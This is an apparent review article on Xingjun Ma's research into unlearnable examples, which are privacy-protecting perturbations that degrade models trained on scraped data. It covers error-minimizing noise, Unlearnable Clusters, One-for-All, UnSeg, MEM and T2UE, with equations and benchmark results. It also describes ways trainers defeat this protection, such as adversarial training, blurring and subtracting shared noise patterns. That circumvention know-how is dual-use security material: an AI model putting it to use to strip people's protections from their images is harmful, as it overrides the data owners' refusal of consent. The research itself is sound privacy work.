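# Xingjun Ma's work on unlearnable clusters and unlearnable image-text data

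## The idea of unlearnable data and its weaknesses by 2022

An unlearnable example is an image or other item of data that its owner has altered slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on it performs poorly on ordinary data. People should not be able to see the change in an image. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Security researchers class the technique as data poisoning, which means corrupting a training set to spoil the model, though here the poisoner owns the data and acts in self-defence.

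Researchers developed unlearnable data because companies often train image models on photographs scraped from the web without asking the people in them. The standard example is Clearview AI, which collected face photographs from the internet for commercial face recognition. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the collection at more than three billion images, taken without any user's consent.

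Huang and colleagues assumed that data owners who want to keep their photographs out of such a model control only their own portion of the training data, cannot influence the training, and cannot change anything once the photographs are online. The unauthorized trainer can therefore choose a training method after seeing how the owner protected the data, which led to most of the later problems.

Xingjun Ma is an associate professor of computer science at Fudan University, according to Ma's homepage. Ma co-wrote the 2021 paper while at Deakin University in Australia.

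### Error-minimizing noise

A neural network classifier trains by predicting each image's label, measuring its error with a loss function, and adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss. An image with a loss near zero produces almost no adjustment. Huang and colleagues set out to create this condition artificially by adding noise that pushes each image's loss towards zero before the classifier has learned the image's content. They called it error-minimizing noise.

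Computing the noise takes a model, and the owner does not have the trainer's. The owner uses a surrogate model instead, in this case ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ images, $y_i$ is its label and $\delta_i$ is the noise added to it. The surrogate is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the classification loss. The norm $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the noise budget $\epsilon$ caps it. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. Huang and colleagues used 16/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

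The procedure alternates between the two minimizations, which lower the same loss. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trains for ten steps on the noisy images. The owner then freezes it and updates the noise. Each update moves every colour value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips any noise that exceeds the budget. For noise made image by image, the owner repeats this update twenty times before training the surrogate again. The process stops when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

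Sample-wise noise gives every image its own pattern, while class-wise noise uses one pattern for all the images in a class. Generating class-wise noise takes roughly 10% of the time of ordinary training, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise, and an owner can take it ready-made from a public dataset. But anyone who obtains one original image and its protected copy can subtract the pattern from the whole class. Both forms also assume that the owner knows which labels the trainer will use, an assumption that Ma and others dropped in 2023.

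Unlearnable data affects a model's training, whereas an adversarial example makes an already trained model err at test time. Unlike unlearnable data, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that lets an attacker steer a model's predictions, does not protect data, because the model stays accurate on clean images.

### What the 2021 experiments found

A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached about 95% test accuracy. When trained on images with sample-wise noise, it reached 19.93%, and with class-wise noise 16.42%, while guessing would give 10%. The noise also worked on models that did not closely resemble the surrogate. DenseNet-121, for instance, fell to 20.25% with sample-wise noise and 14.71% with class-wise noise. VGG-11, an older design, was somewhat less affected by sample-wise noise, reaching 29%.

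Those figures come from protecting the entire training set, which no individual can do. When Huang and colleagues protected a random 80% of it with sample-wise noise, the model reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The protected images therefore contributed very little, as their owners wanted, but the trainer still got a good model. A different test, which suits the individual owner better, put noise on every training picture of a bird and on nothing else. The model then recognized 46 of 1,000 clean test birds under sample-wise noise and one under class-wise noise, while its accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed.

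Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to face recognition. They picked 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace, a set of face photographs, and protected every training image of those people with noise computed from 100 people in a different dataset. A model trained on the resulting data identified clean photographs of the 50 with 16% accuracy, compared with 86% for everyone else.

The method worked much less well on face verification, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.9503 for the 50 protected people, barely lower than the 0.9659 for the others. The score fell to 0.5321 only when Huang and colleagues protected the whole of WebFace. They reasoned that verification relies on a general feature extractor, the part of the network that turns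 a face into a list of measurements, and that the unprotected faces were more than enough to train one.

### The case for self-defence

Erfani (2021), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argued for the technique to a general audience in *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own*. She argued that people have a "digital right" to control their data and should be able to protect it as they protect a house. She described neural networks as "lazy learners" that ignore examples they find easy, and suggested that people could treat their photographs before sharing them and that companies could release proprietary data in protected form. The project page, also titled *Unlearnable Examples*, promised an app.

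Fawkes, an earlier tool, alters photographs to defeat face recognition. Emily Wenger, who worked on it, told MIT Technology Review that regulation might help in the long run but that companies would keep exploiting loopholes, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department. She said tools like Fawkes fill the gap between what is legal and what people want.

This is hard to fault as an argument about who ought to decide, but the technical promise attached to it was too strong. Erfani wrote that a face-recognition system trained on someone's protected photographs would no longer recognize that person on CCTV. The 16% result supports her claim for a classifier with one output per known person, provided that every training photograph of the person carries the noise. The verification result is evidence against her claim, and a service that matches a new face against a large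 gallery works much more like verification. The methods were also slow to reach practical use. In *New research could block AI learning from your online content*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced a related method presented in 2025 but still described it as theoretical and validated only in a controlled laboratory setting.

### Noise as a shortcut

The original explanation, that a loss near zero leaves nothing to learn, turned out to be incomplete. Yu and colleagues labeled each noise pattern with the class of its image, then fitted a linear model to classify the noise alone. A linear model, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, reached 49.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but 100% on error-minimizing noise. Huang and colleagues had seen no explicit correlation between sample-wise noise and the labels, but the optimization had evidently created one.

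The noise is a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label and that the model learns instead of the real content. Natural photographs also contain shortcuts, such as the grass behind most cows. Yu and colleagues were surprised that a network would rely on shortcuts too faint for people to see.

To check that separability was responsible for the effect, they built noise with no other useful property. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner per class, and enlarged each coordinate into a small square patch so that the pattern would survive cropping. They then scaled the noise down until it was invisible and added it to the images. They used neither a surrogate model nor the images themselves to make the noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 13.54% accuracy, lower than the 19.93% for error-minimizing noise. Making the patterns took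 under three seconds, compared with nearly an hour for error-minimizing noise. This is strong evidence that a shortcut is sufficient, and it makes the surrogate look like a slow way to create one.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) later reported that a model picks up both the image content and the noise early in training, but soon gets stuck on the noise, beginning in the layers nearest the input. The noise is a shortcut that works only while the training procedure rewards the model for using it.

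### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, a standard way of making models robust, weakens this protection. At each step, the trainer changes every image slightly, within a set radius, in the direction that most raises the loss, and trains on the changed image. This makes faint patterns unreliable. Huang and colleagues tried it on their own noise and got 85% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10. Tripling the noise budget to 24/255 lowered accuracy only to 79%. They pointed out that the trainer still lost about ten percentage points compared with ordinary training on clean data.

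Nearly all of that loss came from adversarial training itself, and the noise accounted for less than one point. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) ran adversarial training on both clean and protected images. At a radius of 4/255, training on clean images gave 89.51% accuracy and training on protected images gave 88.62%.

Their remedy was to build the trainer's move into the optimization:

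$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The new symbol $\eta_i$ is the change that an adversarial trainer would make, and $\rho$ is the maximum size of that change. The owner now looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change. This requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $\rho$, since otherwise the trainer's change could cancel the noise. Fu and colleagues also had to average over random transformations of the image while computing the noise, because without this step the noise gave no protection against adversarial training.

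With a budget of 8/255, the robust noise cut the accuracy of adversarial training at radius 4/255 to 48.16%. This is a real improvement, but a model that is right about half the time on ten classes has still learned a good deal. Partial coverage is the more serious problem. With 80% of the images protected, adversarial training at that radius reached 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% when it used only the clean 20%. The protected images added almost nine points, so owners no longer had even the modest assurance that their own pictures would contribute nothing. Researchers were still working on robust noise in July 2026, when *DiffUE* (2026) moved the alterations from pixels to an image's semantic representation.

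### Training without labels

The trainer can also start without labels. In contrastive pretraining, a model learns to give matching items similar representations and, in most versions, to push mismatched ones apart. SimCLR, a common method for images, treats two randomly altered copies of the same image as a match. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses an image encoder and a text encoder to match images with their captions. Noise that predicts a class label doesn't obviously help a model with either task.

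In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), including Ma, tested whether noise made for one kind of training also protects data against another. They pretrained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, on CIFAR-10 images protected by noise made for supervised training, then fitted a linear classifier to the representations. They also tested the reverse, using supervised training on images protected by noise that Hao He, Kaiwen Zha and Dina Katabi had designed against contrastive training. Each kind of noise failed almost completely outside the setting it was made for.

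| Noise on the training images | Accuracy after supervised training | Accuracy after SimCLR pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 14.74% | 89.79% |
| He, Zha and Katabi's contrastive noise | 92.86% | 47.78% |
| Ren and colleagues' combined noise | 10.67% | 52.38% |

The combined noise in the last row builds on Yu and colleagues' finding. If linear separability is what defeats supervised training, an owner can optimize for it directly while also optimizing against contrastive training. Ren and colleagues scored separability with

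$$L_S=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s noise patterns from their own mean, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$. The score is low when each class's patterns sit close together and far from those of other classes. The owner then minimizes the contrastive loss plus a weighted $L_S$, alternating between surrogate and noise as in the 2021 method. The result has a family resemblance within each class, which supervised training latches on to, and variation from image to image, which occupies contrastive training.

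Noise of this kind can also be reused on new images, which helps anyone whose collection keeps growing, because the separability score does not involve the images. When Ren and colleagues applied patterns computed on CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, supervised accuracy on the new set was 9.77%, compared with 27.59% for error-minimizing noise transferred the same way.

The protection was only partial against contrastive training. Accuracy was still 52% with SimCLR and 63% with MoCo, a similar method. Both tests make the protection look stronger than it is, because the trainer used the same contrastive algorithm that the owner had used to make the noise. Computing the separability score also requires the class label of every image, even though contrastive training uses no labels.

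## Unlearnable clusters and the problem of unknown labels, 2023

An owner who needs a label for every image has to guess which labels a scraper will use. A company that collects a photograph of a pug on a sofa may label it "pug", "dog" or "living room". In *Unlearnable Clusters*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) pointed out that existing methods all assumed the owner and the unauthorized trainer would use the same labels. They proposed a label-agnostic setting, in which the owner does not know which labels the trainer will assign or how many there will be.

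Jiaming Zhang of Beijing Jiaotong University is the paper's first author. Ma, by then at Fudan, and Jitao Sang are its corresponding authors.

### Why noise tied to one labelling fails

Pets, one of the datasets in the paper, contains photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog. If the owner adds a different noise pattern to each breed's photographs and the trainer uses the same 37 labels, each pattern matches exactly one label. A model can then classify every training image correctly from the noise alone.

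Suppose the trainer merges the breeds into five groups. Each group then contains about seven patterns, which have nothing in common because the owner optimized them to mark different classes, so the model has to learn each one separately. The real content may also become easier to use, because cats in general are easier to tell from large dogs than one long-haired cat breed is from another. Merging therefore weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. A labelling that cuts across breeds weakens it more. If the trainer sorts the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, each breed's pattern appears under both labels and doesn't help the model predict either.

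### Clusters in place of labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the owner's labels with groups of images that a neural network represents in similar ways. They called the method Unlearnable Clusters (UC).

The owner first passes every image through a surrogate model and keeps its features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its classification layer. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the images into $p$ groups. It assigns each image to the nearest of $p$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues used $p=10$, so the images of the 37 breeds in Pets are sorted into ten clusters that need not follow breed.

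Next, the owner trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a noise pattern. Each cluster gets a generator with freshly initialized parameters, which the owner trains by solving

$$\theta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f_s(x+G(\sigma;\theta_i)),\ g(\mu_{C_i})\big)$$

Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th cluster and $\mu_{C_i}$ is its centre. The surrogate $f_s$ turns an image into features, and $G$ is the generator, with parameters $\theta_i$ and random input $\sigma$. The function $g$ replaces each centre with the next cluster's centre, and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of features. The generator therefore learns a pattern that, added to any image in cluster 1, makes the surrogate represent it like an image from cluster 2. The noise budget is 16/255. The noise is cluster-wise, with ten patterns for the whole dataset, and the calculation doesn't use class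 labels.

Zhang and colleagues explained that a classifier relies on images of the same kind having similar features ("uniformity") and images of different kinds having different ones ("discrepancy"), and that the noise is meant to disrupt both. In their conference slides, they described the clusters as first "aggregated" and then "spun", meaning that the noise gathers each cluster around a single point that belongs to a different cluster.

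The shortcut account from 2021 explains part of this. Images with similar features tend to share a label under most sensible labellings, so a cluster's pattern should predict something about the label whatever scheme the trainer picks. But ten patterns cannot separate 37 breeds, so a model would still have to use the picture to tell apart the breeds within a cluster. The slides add another part of the explanation, the universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern that fools a trained model on almost any image. Such a pattern can act as a feature itself and also "overwrite" the features of the image beneath it. If UC's noise does the same, it hides the image's content as well as providing a shortcut.

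### CLIP as the surrogate

UC depends on the surrogate's features. If the surrogate represents two flower species identically, K-means cannot separate them. Noise that changes the surrogate's features may also have little effect on another model's features. According to the slides, the choice of surrogate is understudied, and the surrogate must both represent images well and have training data that covers the kind of image the owner wants to protect.

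CLIP is a natural candidate on both counts, since it learned from a very large and varied collection of captioned images. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two versions of their method, UC with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier as the surrogate and UC-CLIP with CLIP's image encoder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later added in *One for All* that CLIP's features are less tied to any one labelling because it trained on descriptions instead of a fixed list of classes.

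### The 2023 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on six image datasets and trained three target models (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and RegNetX) on the protected images. They compared the results with five earlier methods, including error-minimizing noise, in the label-agnostic setting, which puts methods that need labels at a disadvantage.

On Pets, a ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 62.31% accuracy. UC cut this to 12.21% and UC-CLIP to 4.69%, compared with 2.7% for random guessing among the 37 breeds. The gap between UC and UC-CLIP is good evidence for the argument about surrogates, because the two versions differ only in the surrogate.

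Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. This was a harder test because the data owner knows little about the model such a service trains. They used a ViT-B/32 surrogate to make the noise for Cars, a dataset of car models, and uploaded the protected data to both services. Accuracy fell from 83.74% to 11.49% on PaddlePaddle. The protection was weaker on Azure, where accuracy fell from 48.45% to 22.47%, still nearly half of the original.

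UC did worst on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. It left ResNet-18 at 54.80% accuracy, about the same as the 55.12% for DeepConfuse, a 2019 method that trains an auto-encoder to produce the noise. With RegNetX as the target, UC was clearly behind, at 56.10% against 49.88%. It also trailed one of the baselines on Flowers when the target was EfficientNet-B1. A model that is right more than half the time on 100 classes is useful, so UC gave little practical protection on this ImageNet subset.

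To test unknown labels, Zhang and colleagues protected the images in Pets, then merged its 37 breeds into smaller numbers of groups. Both versions still pushed accuracy down towards chance. This experiment bears most closely on the paper's main claim, but merging breeds is a mild form of relabelling because it leaves every breed intact. Sorting the photographs by location or by owner would be a harder test of the clusters.

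They also considered a trainer who pretrains with SimCLR, which uses no labels and had overcome error-minimizing noise. UC's noise still lowered accuracy. This fits the design, since the noise acts on features, which models have to learn with or without labels.

### Who could use it

These results assume that every training image carries the noise. Zhang and colleagues defended the assumption with the example of a social media company, which could protect everything its users upload before it is scraped. The argument is stronger for UC than for earlier methods. The company doesn't know what its users' photographs will be used for, so it could hardly choose labels for them, and unlike someone with thirty holiday pictures, it has enough images to form meaningful clusters.

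A scraper that collects from many sites will still end up with a mixture of protected and clean images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on such a mixture, the protected images contributed almost nothing, and the model learned from the clean ones. They concluded that "only those who adopt the technique will get protected", the same modest assurance that Huang and colleagues had offered in 2021. A platform can therefore withhold its own users' pictures from a model but can't stop anyone from building the model with other people's.

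Sharing ten patterns across a whole platform also makes the protection easier to remove. As with class-wise noise, a single original and its protected copy reveal the pattern for the whole group, and the platform's users would have millions of such pairs. A trainer who collected one pair from each cluster could remove the patterns from most of the site's images if they could work out which cluster each image belonged to.

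The paper's own robustness test is narrower than this. It covers four kinds of augmentation, the random changes a trainer makes to images during training. Gaussian smoothing, a slight blur, restored the most accuracy, raising it from 12.21% to 24.26% for UC. The model was still poor, but a blur is about the easiest thing a trainer can try, and it nearly doubled the accuracy. The test leaves out adversarial training, which had already undone error-minimizing noise, and purification, which removes noise from the images before training. The target models also started from random parameters, whereas trainers often start from a pretrained model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that pretraining lets a model learn despite unlearnable noise.

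### The 2025 retest

In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to protect image-text pairs and used UC as one of the baselines. They trained six target models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, with every training image protected.

| Target model | CIFAR-10, unprotected | CIFAR-10, UC | CIFAR-100, unprotected | CIFAR-100, UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.34% | 79.41% | 65.98% | 41.38% |
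| ResNet-50 | 85.56% | 79.18% | 47.44% | 37.28% |
| VGG-11 | 84.65% | 82.31% | 57.78% | 56.94% |
| VGG-13 | 86.30% | 85.43% | 61.50% | 56.83% |
| GoogLeNet | 89.89% | 80.29% | 69.74% | 40.38% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.81% | 85.99% | 70.29% | 66.52% |

On CIFAR-10, UC lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about eleven percentage points and VGG-13's by less than one. Error-minimizing noise, the method UC was supposed to improve on, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to between 11% and 16%. UC lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-100 for some target models, but VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 still lost only a few points.

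Training loss usually collapses early on unlearnable data, but Ma and colleagues found that with UC it closely followed the loss of clean training. They took this as a failure to make the data truly unlearnable. The loss curve alone doesn't prove that, because UC is designed to displace features, not to drive the training loss to zero. But together with a test accuracy of 79%, it suggests that the model was learning much the same things as it would from clean images.

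The 2023 and 2025 tests differ in several ways, so the table does not show a failed replication. The 2023 test used photographs from datasets such as Pets and Cars, while the 2025 test used CIFAR images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. The 2023 noise had a budget of 16/255. In 2025, Ma and colleagues gave their own noise a budget of 8/255 and did not state UC's separately. The 2025 trainer used the standard CIFAR labels, which the competing methods could exploit and which UC ignores by design. The surrogate was a ResNet (the paper gives ResNet-18 in one place and ResNet-50 in another), so the test covered plain UC but not UC-CLIP. Ma and colleagues did not vary these conditions one at a time, and their paper doesn't identify the cause of UC's weaker result. An owner can conclude that UC's success on Pets does not carry over to every kind of image, and that a method that doesn't need labels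 can be much weaker when the trainer uses the obvious ones.

### One generator for every dataset

UC also has to compute new clusters and train ten new generators for each new collection. Chen and colleagues objected to this computation and called the clustering unstable because it depends on the starting point and the number of clusters. At the ICML conference in 2024, they presented a method that trains a single generator meant to work on any image under any labels.

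The generator takes an image together with CLIP's representation of it and produces noise for that image. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so Chen and colleagues could use words where UC used cluster centres. During training they find the text concept least like the protected image and the $k$ concepts most like it, and they minimize

$$L=d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat t)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\tilde t_j)\big)$$

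where $x'$ is the protected image, $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $\hat t$ is the opposite concept, the $\tilde t_j$ are the similar ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the image towards a concept that has nothing to do with it, and the second pushes it away from the concepts that describe it. They used $k=5$ and trained on the whole of ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. After that, protecting a new picture takes one pass through the generator, with no further training.

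For the test, they applied noise learned on ImageNet to five other datasets, then merged each dataset's labels into 20 groups by clustering CLIP's representations of the label names. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 after training on each version.

| Noise on the training images | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.16% | 75.67% | 56.95% | 62.96% | 56.14% |
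| Ren and colleagues' combined noise | 23.27% | 53.30% | 20.14% | 33.01% | 39.63% |
| UC | 19.51% | 62.34% | 19.98% | 43.67% | 41.55% |
| One-for-All | 7.24% | 29.58% | 19.21% | 19.19% | 28.74% |

One-for-All gave the best protection on all five datasets, by a wide margin on four of them. UC was designed for unknown labels, yet it did worse on Flowers, Food and SUN than Ren and colleagues' noise, which requires labels to compute. Relabelling Pets also raised accuracy under UC, from 13.79% with the original 37 breeds to 19.51% with the 20 merged groups. The rise was similar in proportion to the one for Ren and colleagues' noise (15.99% to 23.27%), and some of it occurred because 20 groups are easier to guess than 37 breeds. Chen and colleagues were testing UC outside its intended use, with noise made on one dataset and applied to another, so the results are better evidence of how well UC transfers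 than of how well it protects the dataset it was made for.

One-for-All has weaknesses too. UC protected the Cars dataset better against several target models. MobileNetV2, for example, reached 25.32% accuracy under One-for-All but only 7.98% under UC. Chen and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of cars in ImageNet. Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy under One-for-All to as much as 34.10%. The generator is also built for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and when Chen and colleagues resized CIFAR images to fit, it protected them less well than two older methods did. Li, Cai and colleagues addressed the image-size problem in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (2025). They trained a generator on artificially varied images, tied its noise to the class names, and reported protection that held across image sizes and datasets.

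## Protecting image-text pairs, 2024 to 2025

Trainers may also use scraped photographs for image segmentation models, which learn to outline each object from training images with the outlines already drawn. Researchers had designed unlearnable noise to reveal one label per picture, not the shape and position of each object in it.

In *UnSeg*, with Ma as corresponding author, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to segmentation. They turned the Segment Anything Model (SAM), Meta's general-purpose segmentation model, into a noise generator meant to work on any image. They froze SAM's parameters and added three small trainable vectors to the part of the network that draws outlines. The owner marks an object, and the generator produces the noise in one pass, limited to 8/255 inside the object and 2/255 elsewhere. They alternated between training the generator and training a surrogate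 with SAM's architecture, much as in the 2021 method. Full-strength noise lowered the loss so fast that the surrogate hardly learned, so they used a smaller limit during training and restored the full one when protecting images.

The noise cut a segmentation model's average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, from 43.7 to 4.0. Average precision is the usual score for how well a model finds and outlines objects. On another dataset, however, saving the protected images as JPEGs weakened the protection, raising the model's score from 5.8% to 44.8%, compared with 75.1% for training on unprotected images.

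UnSeg's noise also has limits outside segmentation. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* that UnSeg lowered scene-recognition accuracy only from 71.0% to 68.9%, while their own generator, trained to cope with unfamiliar tasks, lowered it to 45.2%. In *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed a method for data such as heart traces and power readings that lets the owner choose which parts of a series to protect. Adding noise to 20% of each series cut average accuracy on ten datasets from 84% to 12%.

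### Why captions are harder than labels

In each training step, CLIP learns to match the pictures in a batch with their captions. There are no classes, so a shortcut has to link a picture to one caption among many.

In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) explained why image-text pairs are hard to protect. (Ma was not involved in this work.) In CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images share each label, so an owner can give them similar noise and the model sees the same link between noise and label thousands of times. Captions are nearly all different, and their representations are widely scattered. The noise on each image therefore has to be linked to a different representation, and the model gets few chances to learn any one link. Ready-made class patterns, like the random patches of Yu and colleagues, do not work without classes.

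Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on protected pairs and tested them on retrieval, where the model gets a clean picture and ranks a set of captions. They measured Hit@10, the share of queries whose match is in the top ten. Error-minimizing noise on the pictures alone lowered Hit@10 from 22.7% to 13.8% on Flickr8k, which has 6,000 training images, and from 65.1% to 1.7% on MSCOCO, the captioned version of COCO, which has more than 82,000. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to captions lying closer together in a larger collection. Captions seem to be much less of an obstacle to this older noise when there is more data, and the noise did better than their argument suggests.

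### Adding trigger words

Their own method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), changes the caption as well as the picture. It adds three or five "trigger" words to the front of the caption and optimizes them together with the noise:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_{f}\ L\big(f(I+\delta,\ T\oplus t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a picture, $T$ its caption, $\delta$ the noise, $t$ the trigger, $T\oplus t$ the caption with the trigger attached, $f$ the surrogate, and $L$ the contrastive loss. The owner can now change both the picture and the caption to bring them closer together, which gives the model an easier link to learn than one between noise and an unchanged caption.

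The noise updates work as in 2021. Words are harder to optimize because they can't be changed by small amounts. The procedure therefore starts with a trigger of repeated "the" or "a", uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would lower the loss, and tries the most promising ones. While updating the noise, it also shuffles the captions within the batch but keeps the correct trigger with each picture. This ties the noise to the trigger instead of the caption's meaning.

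On Flickr30k, which has 29,000 training images, MEM with three trigger words cut image-to-text Hit@10 from 46.5% to 3.8%. Error-minimizing noise cut it to 9.6%, and random guessing would score 1.0%.

The triggers are easy to see, though. One caption about a man and two dogs in the snow had "Conde matsu grinding" added to the start. Liu and colleagues also tried using only words that a language model rated as plausible. This produced "There he saw" for the same caption, but the protection was weaker. A trainer who rewrites or trims captions would remove either trigger.

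Liu and colleagues also tested a trainer who starts from OpenAI's released CLIP models, which is more realistic than training from scratch. They gave 200 celebrities new names and fine-tuned the models to match photographs of their faces to those names. Noise made with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP cut Hit@10 on that version from 80.7% to 6.7%. The same noise gave almost no protection on ViT-B/32, which has a transformer as its image encoder; Hit@10 fell only from 94% to 93.3%. They suggested that the different architecture and starting parameters were responsible. MEM is also specific to contrastive training, and Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, treat large vision-language models as a separate problem.

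### The zero-contact argument

MEM is also slow. Ma and colleagues timed the three-word version on Flickr30k for their 2025 paper on T2UE, and it took 36.2 hours. Few people could run that at home, so most would have to give the pictures they wanted to protect to an outside service, which could leak or misuse them. Ma and colleagues called this a paradox and argued that it had held back practical use of the technique.

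T2UE, short for "text-to-unlearnable example", avoids the problem by making the noise from the caption alone. The owner sends the caption to the service, gets noise back, and adds it to the picture on their own device. Ma and colleagues called this "zero-contact data protection".

The argument works well against methods that optimize noise for each new collection. It is weaker against UnSeg or One-for-All, whose trained generators need only one pass per image, so an owner could download the generator and protect a picture without showing it to anyone. An owner could also download T2UE's generator, which would keep the caption private too.

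An owner who uses a service still has to give it the caption. Liu and colleagues had assumed that people's posts contain names, phone numbers and addresses, and a caption with those in it may be as sensitive as the photograph. The service also knows the noise it made, so once the protected picture is online, it can search for it by its caption and subtract the noise to recover something close to the original. Zero contact therefore gives less protection to the pictures people post, which are the ones that need unlearnable noise, than to pictures that never become public.

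### How T2UE makes noise from a caption

CLIP's text encoder first turns the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A generator then takes the embedding and a vector of random numbers as input. Ma and colleagues adapted this generator from SSA-GAN, an earlier text-to-image network. They preferred it to a diffusion model, the usual choice for image generation, because it needs less memory and training time.

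The generator begins with a small grid of features computed from the random vector and enlarges it block by block until it has the size of an image. The caption influences every block through the normalization step:

$$\gamma(e)\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(h)+\epsilon_{bn}}}+\beta(e)$$

Here $h$ is the block's features, with mean $\mu(h)$ and variance $\sigma^2(h)$, and $\epsilon_{bn}$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Small networks compute the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the caption embedding $e$, whereas an ordinary network learns one fixed scale and shift. Different captions therefore produce different noise.

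Ma and colleagues trained the generator on MSCOCO, using CLIP's frozen image encoder $f_I$ and text encoder $f_T$ as the surrogate. For a batch of $N$ pairs, it solves

$$\min_{\theta_G}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(\{f_I(I_i+\delta_i),\ f_T(T_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)\Big],\qquad \delta_i=G\big(f_T(T_i),z_i;\theta_G\big),\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

where $G$ is the generator, $\theta_G$ its parameters and $z_i$ the random vector. InfoNCE is the standard contrastive loss. Its image-to-text half is

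$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between noisy picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. The other half does the same with captions as the queries.

The loss is low when each noisy picture is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch, so the generator learns to produce noise that makes a picture match its caption more closely. (One figure caption in the paper wrongly describes training as minimizing image-text similarity.) A new model trained on the protected pairs can then match them using the noise, so training pushes it less to learn what is in the pictures. This is error-minimizing noise again, but the 2021 surrogate was trained alongside the noise, whereas CLIP is already trained and stays fixed.

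Training uses images from MSCOCO rather than from the owner. Once trained, the generator needs only a caption and a random vector.

### Retrieval results

Ma and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on three protected datasets. They compared T2UE against error-minimizing noise, MEM, and TAP, a 2021 method that pushes each image towards a wrong target. The table gives image-to-text Hit@10, so lower numbers mean better protection.

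| Noise on the training images | Needs the owner's images | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | Tiny-MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| Error-minimizing noise | Yes | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| TAP | Yes | 14.3% | 39.7% | 7.4% |
| MEM, five-word version without its words | Yes | 17.6% | 47.1% | 29.2% |
| T2UE | No | 11.6% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Random guessing | – | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

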